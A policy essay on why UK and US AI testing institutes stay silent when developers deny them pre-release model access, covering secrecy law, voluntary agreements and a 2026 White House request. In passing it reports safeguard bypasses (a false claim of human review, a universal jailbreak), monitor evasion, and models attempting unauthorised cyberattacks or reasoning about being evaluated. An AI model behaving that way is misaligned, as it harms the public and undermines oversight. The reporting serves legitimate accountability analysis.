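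AISI's work with OpenAI took longer and covered safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, AISI tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing its policy enforcement or retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. OpenAI does not say how long these repairs took.

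Anthropic let both institutes test its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the testers could bypass an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the underlying problem. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took, but it says the institutes' work "materially improved" its security.

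These accounts come mainly from the companies, and both benefit from appearing open to inspection. But the institutes supported the accounts. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute thanks both developers for in-depth access and refers readers to their posts. NIST also refers readers to those posts.

Developers benefit from the institutes' testing, which gives the institutes some bargaining power that the simple model leaves out. A developer that excluded them would lose testers who understand both AI and national security, and might release a model with a flaw that an attacker finds first. This should make a developer less likely to cut off access over one critical statement, so q might be close to p.

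This bargaining power has limits, however. OpenAI ran three other campaigns to test its biological safeguards, with more than 5,000 hours of testing, and worked with other outside partners, so it could probably replace at least part of what AISI does. AISI is also easier to replace than CAISI, because an American developer that stops working with AISI can still get government expertise at home. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits.

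An institute can't easily use this power as a threat, either. If AISI found a flaw in a released chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon, it would surely tell the developer, even one that had refused it access before release, because keeping quiet would endanger the public. A developer that refuses access can therefore still expect to receive some of the most valuable findings. It would lose the chance to fix problems before release and the more thorough testing that cooperation allows. OpenAI, for example, gave AISI versions of its models with some safeguards removed and switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

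Developers also gain politically from cooperating. The Next Web reports that several draft American bills would make evaluation compulsory, and voluntary cooperation gives companies an argument against them. OpenAI has argued that a single national system should replace different state rules, with the federal government leading tests of the most advanced systems and strengthening CAISI in the process. A developer with that aim has good reason to stay on good terms with CAISI. The threat of legislation is weaker in Britain. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that laws might eventually be needed, according to eWeek, but by December the business secretary was publicly opposing compulsory tests.

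### What officials have said about their motives

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, gave the clearest direct evidence of motive when he told TIME in January 2025, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He added that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, the government then asked for the models' weights. The companies found this unacceptable because they feared that other governments would demand the same and had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. The government dropped the request, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. TIME reports that they came to believe it was far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press them and risk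 losing the access AISI needed.

The British government seems to have kept quiet when AI companies rejected its request for deeper access to their models. By November 2023 Clifford was telling MPs that Britain was not asking for the models' weights. Fourteen months later, TIME reported that it had asked for them and the companies had refused.

These statements show that people at AISI and in government wanted to protect their relationships with developers, but not that anyone kept a particular refusal private for that reason. Irving was talking about the voluntary system in general, and TIME's account of what officials believed in 2023 concerns negotiations over the terms of access. When Donelan and Narayan declined to discuss access in Parliament, they cited commercial and security concerns. The explanation is hard to prove because ministers who feared losing access would have good reason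 not to admit it and show developers how strong their position was.

Dependence on voluntary access doesn't explain some of AISI's silence very well. Three unnamed people told TIME that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, a test that was previously unreported. Two of them said it found no significant new risks. Publishing this would probably have made both Google and AISI look good, so fear of offending Google can't explain the secrecy unless Google wanted the test kept private. AISI may have been following a general confidentiality rule.

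Research on AI policy supports the broader worry about dependence but doesn't establish why institutes rarely name refusers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that governments need expertise held by private companies, and that regulations based on this expertise may favour industry. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) warns of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. It also defends the present arrangement on the grounds that companies may cooperate more readily with an institute that leaves regulation to other agencies. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew on conversations with dozens of experts, and many of the evaluators among them said current testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. That suggests dependence can affect which tests get done, but it isn't evidence about who decides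 to keep refusals private.

The evidence about CAISI's motives is more indirect. NIST describes CAISI as having "assisted American AI developers" with security. An organisation that helps developers might see a refusal as a customer declining help, and so have little reason to announce it.

### Investment and public services

Ministers may also stay silent because they want AI companies to invest in Britain and improve its public services. TIME argued in 2025 that the government had an incentive not to antagonise executives who could expand the industry in Britain or withdraw it. This was the magazine's own analysis, not an official's account.

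The government has since signed agreements that make the incentive easier to see. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed that February, covers online government services, support for startups, the supply chain for advanced AI, and continued research with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed that July, discusses using OpenAI's models in justice, defence and education, and OpenAI's possible participation in AI Growth Zones, part of the government's plans for AI infrastructure. It also proposes a new programme for sharing technical information, which might expand OpenAI's partnership with AISI.

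The December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months and includes a promise of access for AISI. It also covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments, another based on England's national curriculum, and priority access to scientific tools for British researchers.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and none contains a promise to keep refusals private. The Google DeepMind memorandum also states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. The memoranda are evidence that ministers had other interests at stake, but not that these interests caused the silence.

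The economic work and the safety testing overlap inside government. DSIT's secretaries of state signed partnerships with the companies that AISI, which DSIT oversaw, was testing. Anthropic says DSIT also selected it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the three memoranda had produced specific, measurable deliverables. In an answer published by DSIT, Narayan mentioned the GOV.UK assistant and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice, then said that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "dozens" of vulnerabilities before releasing their models. In effect, the minister presented commercial cooperation and safety testing as results of the same good relationship. If DSIT had accused one of these companies of refusing a test, it would have been criticising its own partner.

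When it announced its partnership with Google DeepMind, the UK government said that a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in a single month. That figure covers British technology as a whole, so it doesn't show how much these three developers might invest or withhold.

Personal connections are a further concern. In the September 2026 letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Onwurah also raised Anthropic's appointment of Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser, to a global lobbying role. Onwurah saw a clear conflict of interest with his continuing role as chair of ARIA, a public research funder, but did not suggest that he had protected Anthropic while advising the government.

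The timing suggests that the memoranda don't fully explain ministers' silence. Ten months before the government signed the first memorandum, Donelan declined to say which models AISI was testing. In January 2026, Narayan also declined to discuss access to models from Meta and xAI, which are not parties to any of the three memoranda. Ministers might still have wanted investment from those companies, but a general policy of confidentiality, or a wish to protect AISI's access, explains the silence at least as well.

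By July 2026 Narayan was willing to be more specific about cooperation. eWeek reports that he told Parliament AISI was receiving pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, the three developers that had signed memoranda. Under either explanation, the government risked little by naming them, because doing so pleased the companies AISI depended on and showed that the partnerships were working.

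If Parliament gave AISI a legal right to demand models, AISI would have much less reason to fear that publicly naming a developer would lead it to withhold its next model. But a minister who wanted that developer to build public services or invest in Britain would still have a reason not to embarrass it.

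## Commercial secrecy and security as reasons for silence

When ministers have declined to tell Parliament which models AISI could test, they have cited commercial secrecy and security, not a fear of losing access. Both concerns are real, because an institute that tests unreleased models learns things that would help a developer's rivals and things that would help criminals or hostile states. How well the need for secrecy explains the silence about refusals depends on what the institute would disclose and when.

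### What is sensitive, and when

Before launch, the main secret is that the model exists. A company planning a June release would not want a minister to confirm in April that AISI had the model, because rivals could bring forward their own launches and customers might put off buying the current version. Investors would react too. *Complaint* (2026), filed by the American nonprofit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit over the US government's unpublished rules for AI testing, mentions reports that two leading AI companies are preparing stock market listings expected to be among the largest in history. An official who said that a developer had withheld an unreleased model would also reveal that the model exists, so at this stage a refusal is as sensitive as a test.

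During testing, the AI Security Institute (AISI) holds more dangerous information. For their 2025 work on safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, testers could see the classifiers' signals in real time, and OpenAI let AISI read its safety monitor's written reasoning. An attacker with the same access could adjust each attempt until the monitor no longer detected it.

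Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven risks of giving outside testers access to a model, including theft of the model, tampering and stolen login details. Google supported the project, which excluded government regulators from its scope, but a thief would value a government tester's login at least as much as another tester's. A hostile intelligence agency could learn where to look even from an announcement that AISI was testing a model without safeguards.

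Much of this sensitivity fades after launch. CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and by 25 September NIST was directing readers to OpenAI's public account of them. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. On the same day, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did.

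Some detailed results stay sensitive for longer, including working instructions for an attack, flaws the developer cannot quickly fix, and test questions the institute wants to reuse.

### Four possible disclosures

An institute could disclose that it tested a model, what it found, that a developer refused access, or why the developer refused.

The British government has repeatedly disclosed that tests took place. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, without naming the model, and promised to share more "in due course". Officials later said it had tested 16 models in its first year, one of them from OpenAI (MLex, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). When journalists asked about Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in the autumn of 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6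 Astra before its recent public release (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The government evidently did not think that confirming this test after the model's release would harm OpenAI or national security.

An institute has a much better reason to withhold its full findings than to withhold the fact that a developer denied it access. Even then, it can usually publish a summary, such as how often an attack worked, without the prompts that made it work.

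Disclosing a refusal reveals no technical information, because AISI has no weights, prompts or unpatched flaws to leak from a model it never received. The model's existence also stops being secret on launch day. A statement that AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 gives the public the same kind of fact about a product as a statement that it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The first statement is more embarrassing for the developer, but it reveals no trade secret.

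The reasons for a refusal can be more sensitive than the refusal itself. A developer might think the institute's computers are insecure, or another government might have asked the developer to hold the model back. Publishing these reasons could expose a security weakness or a diplomatic exchange. An institute could still disclose the refusal and leave the explanation to the developer.

### The case for withholding a refusal after launch

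Developers probably seldom refuse an institute outright. Suppose AISI asks for a month with a version that has no safeguards, the developer offers five days with the public version, and they fail to agree. AISI could not fairly call this a refusal without describing the offer, but describing it would reveal the terms of a confidential negotiation. Other developers could then refuse to offer more than that in their own talks.

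This argument has some force in disputed cases, but less when the developer supplied nothing. AISI could often avoid accusing anyone or revealing any offers by stating only that it did not have the model before release.

Silence can also be defended on security grounds, because a published list of refusals would show hostile states which models the British government had not examined. Once a model is public, however, those states can examine it themselves, and so can AISI. The argument is stronger for a model that a developer supplies only to selected customers, because an attacker can't just sign up and try it.

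The government's silence has not been consistent, which weakens another possible defence of the policy, that consistent silence stops outsiders from inferring who refused. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office confirmed the test of GPT-6 Astra, which invited outsiders to infer that the developer of Mythos 5.1 had refused access.

Perhaps the best security argument is that AISI's access helps protect the country, so anything that puts access at risk is a security matter. But the harm would come from the developer's reaction, not from an enemy using the information. So this is again the argument about dependence on voluntary access, and it needs the same evidence that AISI would lose future tests if it named a developer. Without that evidence, secrecy seems too weak a reason to withhold the bare fact of a refusal once a model is public, though it may justify silence about the reasons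 for the refusal or about a particular disputed case.

### What the law forbids and what it permits

In most cases the law allows officials to withhold sensitive information but does not require them to, though they sometimes speak as if it did.

| Law | What it protects | Effect | Does the public interest count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Freedom of Information Act, section 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm commercial interests | Permits withholding | Yes |
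| Section 41 | Information received from someone else in confidence | Permits withholding, though the duty of confidence may forbid disclosure | Only as a defence to breach of confidence |
| Section 24 | Information that officials need to withhold to safeguard national security | Permits withholding | Yes |
| Section 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies and certain other security bodies | Permits withholding | No |
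| Section 27 | Information likely to harm foreign relations, or received in confidence from another state | Permits withholding | Yes |
| US Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside government | Permits withholding | No, but the agency must foresee harm |
| US Trade Secrets Act | A similar range of business secrets | Forbids disclosure unless another law authorises it | No |
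| US law on cooperative research agreements | A research partner's confidential business information | Forbids disclosure | No |

Anyone may request information from a British public body under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. An exemption lets the body refuse the request but does not stop a minister from publishing the information. If the table shows that the public interest counts for an exemption, the body must release the information unless the case for withholding it outweighs the case for disclosure. A developer could argue that its sales would suffer if people learned it had refused access. Officials would have to weigh that argument against the public's interest in knowing whether a government had checked a product that millions of people use.

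The exemption for confidential information covers only information that a public body received from somebody else. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's agreement with Ryanair, the Information Tribunal held that a contract between a public body and a company did not generally meet that condition. A developer's email declining to supply a model would meet it, but AISI's own list of the models it had tested probably would not.

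The exemption for security bodies is wider, covering information that such a body supplied "directly or indirectly" or that relates to one, as The National Archives explained in reply to an unrelated request. The head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sat on AISI's advisory board in 2024. That would not make all of AISI's records exempt, but advice from GCHQ about a particular refusal of access might be.

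Public bodies can also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information. If someone asked for the emails in which Meta declined to supply a certain model, the government would disclose Meta's refusal by admitting it had them. When officials refuse to confirm or deny under the commercial, national security or foreign relations exemptions, they must again weigh the public interest. Similarly, under a 1997 Commons resolution, ministers should refuse MPs information only when disclosing it would not be in the public interest. When Donelan and Narayan declined to answer, they named the sensitivities but did not explain how they had weighed them against Parliament's interest in an answer.

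DSIT has released information that it first withheld. The department had cited national security to withhold material about the 2024 general election, but it released some of this while Britain's information regulator was investigating, according to the ICO's decision *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The regulator did not uphold the complaint. DSIT has also given an awkward answer about a named company. When a consultancy asked whether any trials had taken place under the department's memorandum with OpenAI, DSIT confirmed that it had carried out none, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The request did not concern AISI's tests, but the answer shows that the department can say publicly that something expected of a partnership with an AI company has not happened.

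American law is stricter than British law on officials who disclose too much. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and lose their job. Courts have read the Act as covering at least as much as Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency usually has no discretion to release commercial information that falls within that exemption. This gives CAISI officials a personal reason for silence that AISI officials generally lack.

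Information about a refusal falls within Exemption 4 only if it came from outside the government and is commercial in itself. A developer's email meets the first condition, but CAISI's own record of what it has evaluated largely does not. On the second, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023, in a case about suppliers of execution drugs, that information does not qualify as commercial merely because its disclosure would have commercial consequences. If someone sues to obtain government records, the agency has to justify withholding them, and courts read the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case.

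The rules on cooperative research agreements, under which federal laboratories work with companies, also ban disclosure of the partner's confidential business information. They let an agency protect results of the joint work for up to five years if those results would have been confidential had they come from the company. These rules could cover much of what CAISI finds in a model, but they seem less likely to cover a test that never happened or a company that never signed such an agreement.

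### The unpublished access agreements

An access agreement could impose stricter terms than these laws, but neither institute appears to have published one. NIST announced its agreements in press releases. In May 2026 a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but NIST's announcement did not include the updated text. DSIT's published memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover broader partnerships and do not set out detailed terms for tests.

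It is unclear which American confidentiality rules apply to NIST's 2024 testing agreements with developers. NIST has used cooperative research agreements for a consortium of AI companies and researchers, which it announced in 2023 and, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, has since renamed and broadened. It called the testing agreements memoranda of understanding, and its public descriptions don't make clear whether they are also cooperative research agreements.

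At least one request to a British department has specifically mentioned access agreements. In September 2025 someone asked the culture department, which does not run AISI, for all agreements with 14 organisations, two of them Anthropic companies (DCMS, *FOI2025/08916*, 2025). The department refused because finding the documents would cost more than £600, the legal limit for central government, and suggested asking about two or three organisations instead. It did not rule on whether an access agreement was confidential.

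A narrower request to the right department would be harder to refuse on cost, but identifying that department takes some care, because the government's web page for AISI lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, while AISI's own website lists it as part of DSIT. Neither department seems to have published a reply to a request for AISI's access agreements.

AISI says it aims to publish selected results where possible, but this doesn't specify who decides what to publish. A developer might have a veto over publication, a few weeks to check a draft for trade secrets, or no formal role. CAISI refers readers to the companies' own accounts of their security flaws, which is consistent with any of these arrangements.

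Without seeing the agreements, outsiders can't tell whether AISI's silence about a refusal is a choice or a contractual duty. They also can't tell whether confidentiality ends when a model goes on sale, or whether one institute may tell the other that a developer has turned it down. An agreement can bind an institute only towards a company that signed it, so if a developer refused to sign any agreement, the institute would need another reason to keep that refusal private, such as a promise to keep the negotiations confidential.

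### The White House's secret framework

In the summer of 2026 the US government extended this secrecy from individual agreements to the general rules for reviewing models. An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful new model up to 30 days before anyone else received it. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework was supposed to set the confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access, so the rules on what officials may reveal about a test were also unpublished. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes such terms as critical for developers that want to shield their models from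 public information requests.

The president had ordered officials to classify the tests that decide which models the White House's AI evaluation framework covers, but not the framework itself. The White House still won't release the framework publicly. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios. The next day, officials went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether the government wanted to protect national security, avoid comments from outside experts or had another reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

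Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that excluded companies cannot find out why they were excluded. The government agreed in September to a plan for handling the request, but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

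On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page framework for reviewing AI before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the office's letter. To withhold the framework, the government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It claimed commercial confidentiality only for 28 other records, mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early.

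The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark to Axios in August. Officials may have classified the document later, as American rules allow in some circumstances, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The claim about internal deliberation also fits poorly with a document that the White House had called complete and shown to the companies that would use it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

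Protect Democracy's original request, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), also sought records of which companies the government had considered for the framework, which it had invited and which were taking part. Comparing the companies invited with those taking part might have shown which had declined. But Protect Democracy dropped the request for these records when it narrowed its scope in September, so the government never had to say whether they existed or why it would withhold them.

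## When Washington asked developers to hold models back from Britain

Sometimes a developer withholds a model because its own government wants it to. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request gave British ministers an extra reason to keep quiet. If they complained publicly, they would have to blame either a company that might have had little choice or the White House, which would start a public quarrel with an ally.

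### The June export controls

According to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, the White House planned to have intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release. Its Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy, briefed leading AI companies on the plan before the president signed the executive order of 2 June. The final order let companies choose whether to take part.

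On 12 June, ten days after the order, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export control directive, which didn't depend on the company's consent. It required Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals worldwide, including its own foreign employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic cut off all its customers because separating them by nationality would have been difficult.

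The US government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass the models' safeguards, though Anthropic considered it narrow. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. By then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and the site's related coverage. That month, AISI was testing agents that ran on Mythos 5, so the controls can't have kept AISI from using that model for long.

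RUSI concluded that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Anthropic had particular reason to remember this in September. It had also fought the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had gone to court after the government labelled it a supply-chain risk.

### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The two are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards so that partners can do cybersecurity and life sciences work that Fable 5.1 might block.

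About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift, with American companies falling into line with the Trump administration. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people in Britain also feared that only Washington would be allowed to review the most advanced models. Anthropic did not explain its decision.

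AISI could still use Fable 5.1 from launch day, like any other customer. It would have learned something about Mythos 5.1 that way, since the underlying model is the same. But Fable's safeguards would have interfered with the most important tests, such as whether the model could break into a well-defended network, and any findings would have come too late to affect the launch.

Some coverage connected the decision with AISI's embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 in July. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) put those findings in its headline, but noted that Anthropic had not made that connection. Retaliation now looks unlikely, because Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have it either, and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. Anthropic would have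 had no obvious reason to exclude ENISA if it had wanted to punish AISI.

The press also described the episode as a first. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called it the first time any developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, while ITPro, IBTimes UK and Jones said only that it was the first time Anthropic had done so. Both claims are hard to reconcile with 2024 reports that several developers, including Anthropic, had released models without prior testing by AISI. The narrower claim might hold if it covers only the period since Anthropic began giving AISI regular access, or if the 2024 reports were wrong. Reporters had no official record of missed tests to check, so they could easily have mistaken the first refusal to make headlines in 2026 for the first ever.

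### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, which offered an explanation for Anthropic's decision. Politico relied on a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later withheld all its records on the White House's review framework. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

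The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the official justified the request by saying that the developers were American and that the White House had followed the same policy with every new frontier model.

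Neither company publicly confirmed receiving the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. But Anthropic had already written in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to others, including international partners. This suggests that Washington had some say in who received the model, though Anthropic did not mention there that the White House had asked it to exclude AISI in particular.

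The timing leaves some doubt about whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. Later articles date the request to September, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The White House may have made its wishes known earlier, since the June order already put the US government ahead of other partners. Politico reported that Anthropic "appeared" to have complied, and the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

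OpenAI's conduct also complicates the official's account of a policy covering every new frontier model. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, which would have been consistent with the policy. Otherwise, OpenAI either ignored the policy or shared the model before the White House told it to wait.

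### Which models AISI missed

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the White House request to three other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treats Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company confirmed this. All three models went on sale on 22 September, two days before Politico published its story, so AISI could use the public versions by then. It may still have lost time with the models before launch and access to versions with fewer safeguards.

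If developers did withhold those three models, the official's security argument fits them poorly. Delaying a foreign government's access to a dangerous model makes sense while American networks prepare for it. But once the public can use a model, giving a foreign testing institute access adds little risk, unless the institute receives a version with the safeguards removed.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could now share models with AISI before release "without running afoul of" the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), Butcher adds that the reversal also covered Google DeepMind, which Politico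 had not named when it reported the original request.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that by late October both AISI and Anthropic had commented on how Anthropic's newer models compared with Mythos 5, and that they disagreed about why the newer ones behaved better. This suggests that AISI had regained some access, including to newer models, but not that it had them before launch.

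AISI's December publication *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* is better evidence. It reports results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model AISI had missed. AISI is very unlikely to have had this version if Anthropic had still been excluding it. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The result doesn't show how long AISI had the model before the November launch.

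| Model | Launch in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Tested before launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, approved partners only | None before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld before launch; Anthropic did not confirm |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the White House request; OpenAI did not confirm |
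| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested in a pre-release version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Tested with cyber safeguards disabled; timing unclear |

The last row comes from the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Ordinary customers can't switch off a model's safeguards, so OpenAI must have given AISI special access, though possibly after launch.

### What the British government said

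The Cabinet Office commented on the Mythos 5.1 story in September, before Politico reported the White House request. Its spokesperson told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, to make models safer", and added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

The whole statement may be true, since AISI had been working on Mythos 5 that summer and a company can withhold one model while cooperating on another. But the story was about Mythos 5.1, which the spokesperson did not mention. A reader who saw only the statement might think Anthropic had given AISI everything it wanted.

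The spokesperson also said Britain "will continue to test the most advanced models". Anthropic had just described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work, and AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch. In its reply, the Cabinet Office could have updated Narayan's July statement to Parliament about Anthropic's cooperation.

The spokesperson came closest to complaining when they said that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". With hindsight, this might have been aimed at Washington, but British ministers have said similar things about AI since the Bletchley summit.

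AISI itself was a little more open. By 25 September its director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan. Institutes rarely admit that they lack access to a named developer's model, but this admission revealed little because de Zoete was confirming what the Financial Times had already published.

British officials who spoke anonymously said more. Some told the Financial Times they feared protectionism, and one confirmed the White House request to Bloomberg. The public therefore learned about the missing model and the American request without any minister having to criticise Anthropic or the White House. This suited the government, but it depended on reporters finding the story and officials being willing to talk.

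After the reversal, Narayan spoke about access on the record. In a speech in London on 12 October, the minister said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). "Keep" overstated Britain's access, since AISI had missed at least one important model. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he was more cautious and said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

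Narayan described AISI's position frankly, but he did so when the news was good. He spoke about dependence in general and did not name the company that had withheld a model or the government that had asked it to.

### Criticising an ally

The American request makes it harder to say who refused. Suppose ministers had announced in early September that Anthropic had denied AISI access to Mythos 5.1. This would have been accurate, since Anthropic decided what to supply, but it would have misled the public if Anthropic was doing what the White House wanted. Reuters writes that the White House "asked" the companies, while Butcher writes that it "ordered" them. The difference may not have mattered much to a company that had been through the June export controls.

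Shaming a developer also works less well when it has refused a test at the White House's request. A company can reverse a commercial decision if bad publicity hurts its sales, but it can't give way so easily when that means defying its own government, which may harm it more than bad headlines in Britain. British officials who wanted access to Mythos 5.1 therefore had more to gain from talking to Washington.

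Criticising Washington in public, however, was awkward for Britain. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met Donald Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Burnham had promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek common international safety standards for AI, while Trump argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves. An open row over AISI's access could have spread to those talks, or to trade and intelligence. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, showed how such a row might go when he wrote that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship".

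The quiet approach may have worked. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph, the administration restored AISI's access after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Narayan publicly gave some credit to a recent AI summit, hosted by King Charles, that brought ministers and technology executives together.

It is hard to tell how much the British government's silence contributed to the reversal, because the dispute was only partly private. The press had already reported the missing model and the White House request, and the reversal came 17 days after Politico's story. Bad publicity may or may not have helped persuade the administration. Public knowledge of the refusal did not stop AISI from regaining access, which is weak evidence against the fear that disclosure would drive developers away. But that disclosure came from journalists, and nobody knows how the White House would have responded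 to an official British complaint.

AISI still published unflattering findings during the dispute. On 28 September, four days after it became public that the White House wanted OpenAI to hold back new models, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a report on OpenAI's most powerful model. AISI had tested the model before release and found that it attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The tests used simulated scenarios, with the classifiers that block such activity switched off. British officials seem to have been more careful about discussing access than about discussing dangerous behaviour.

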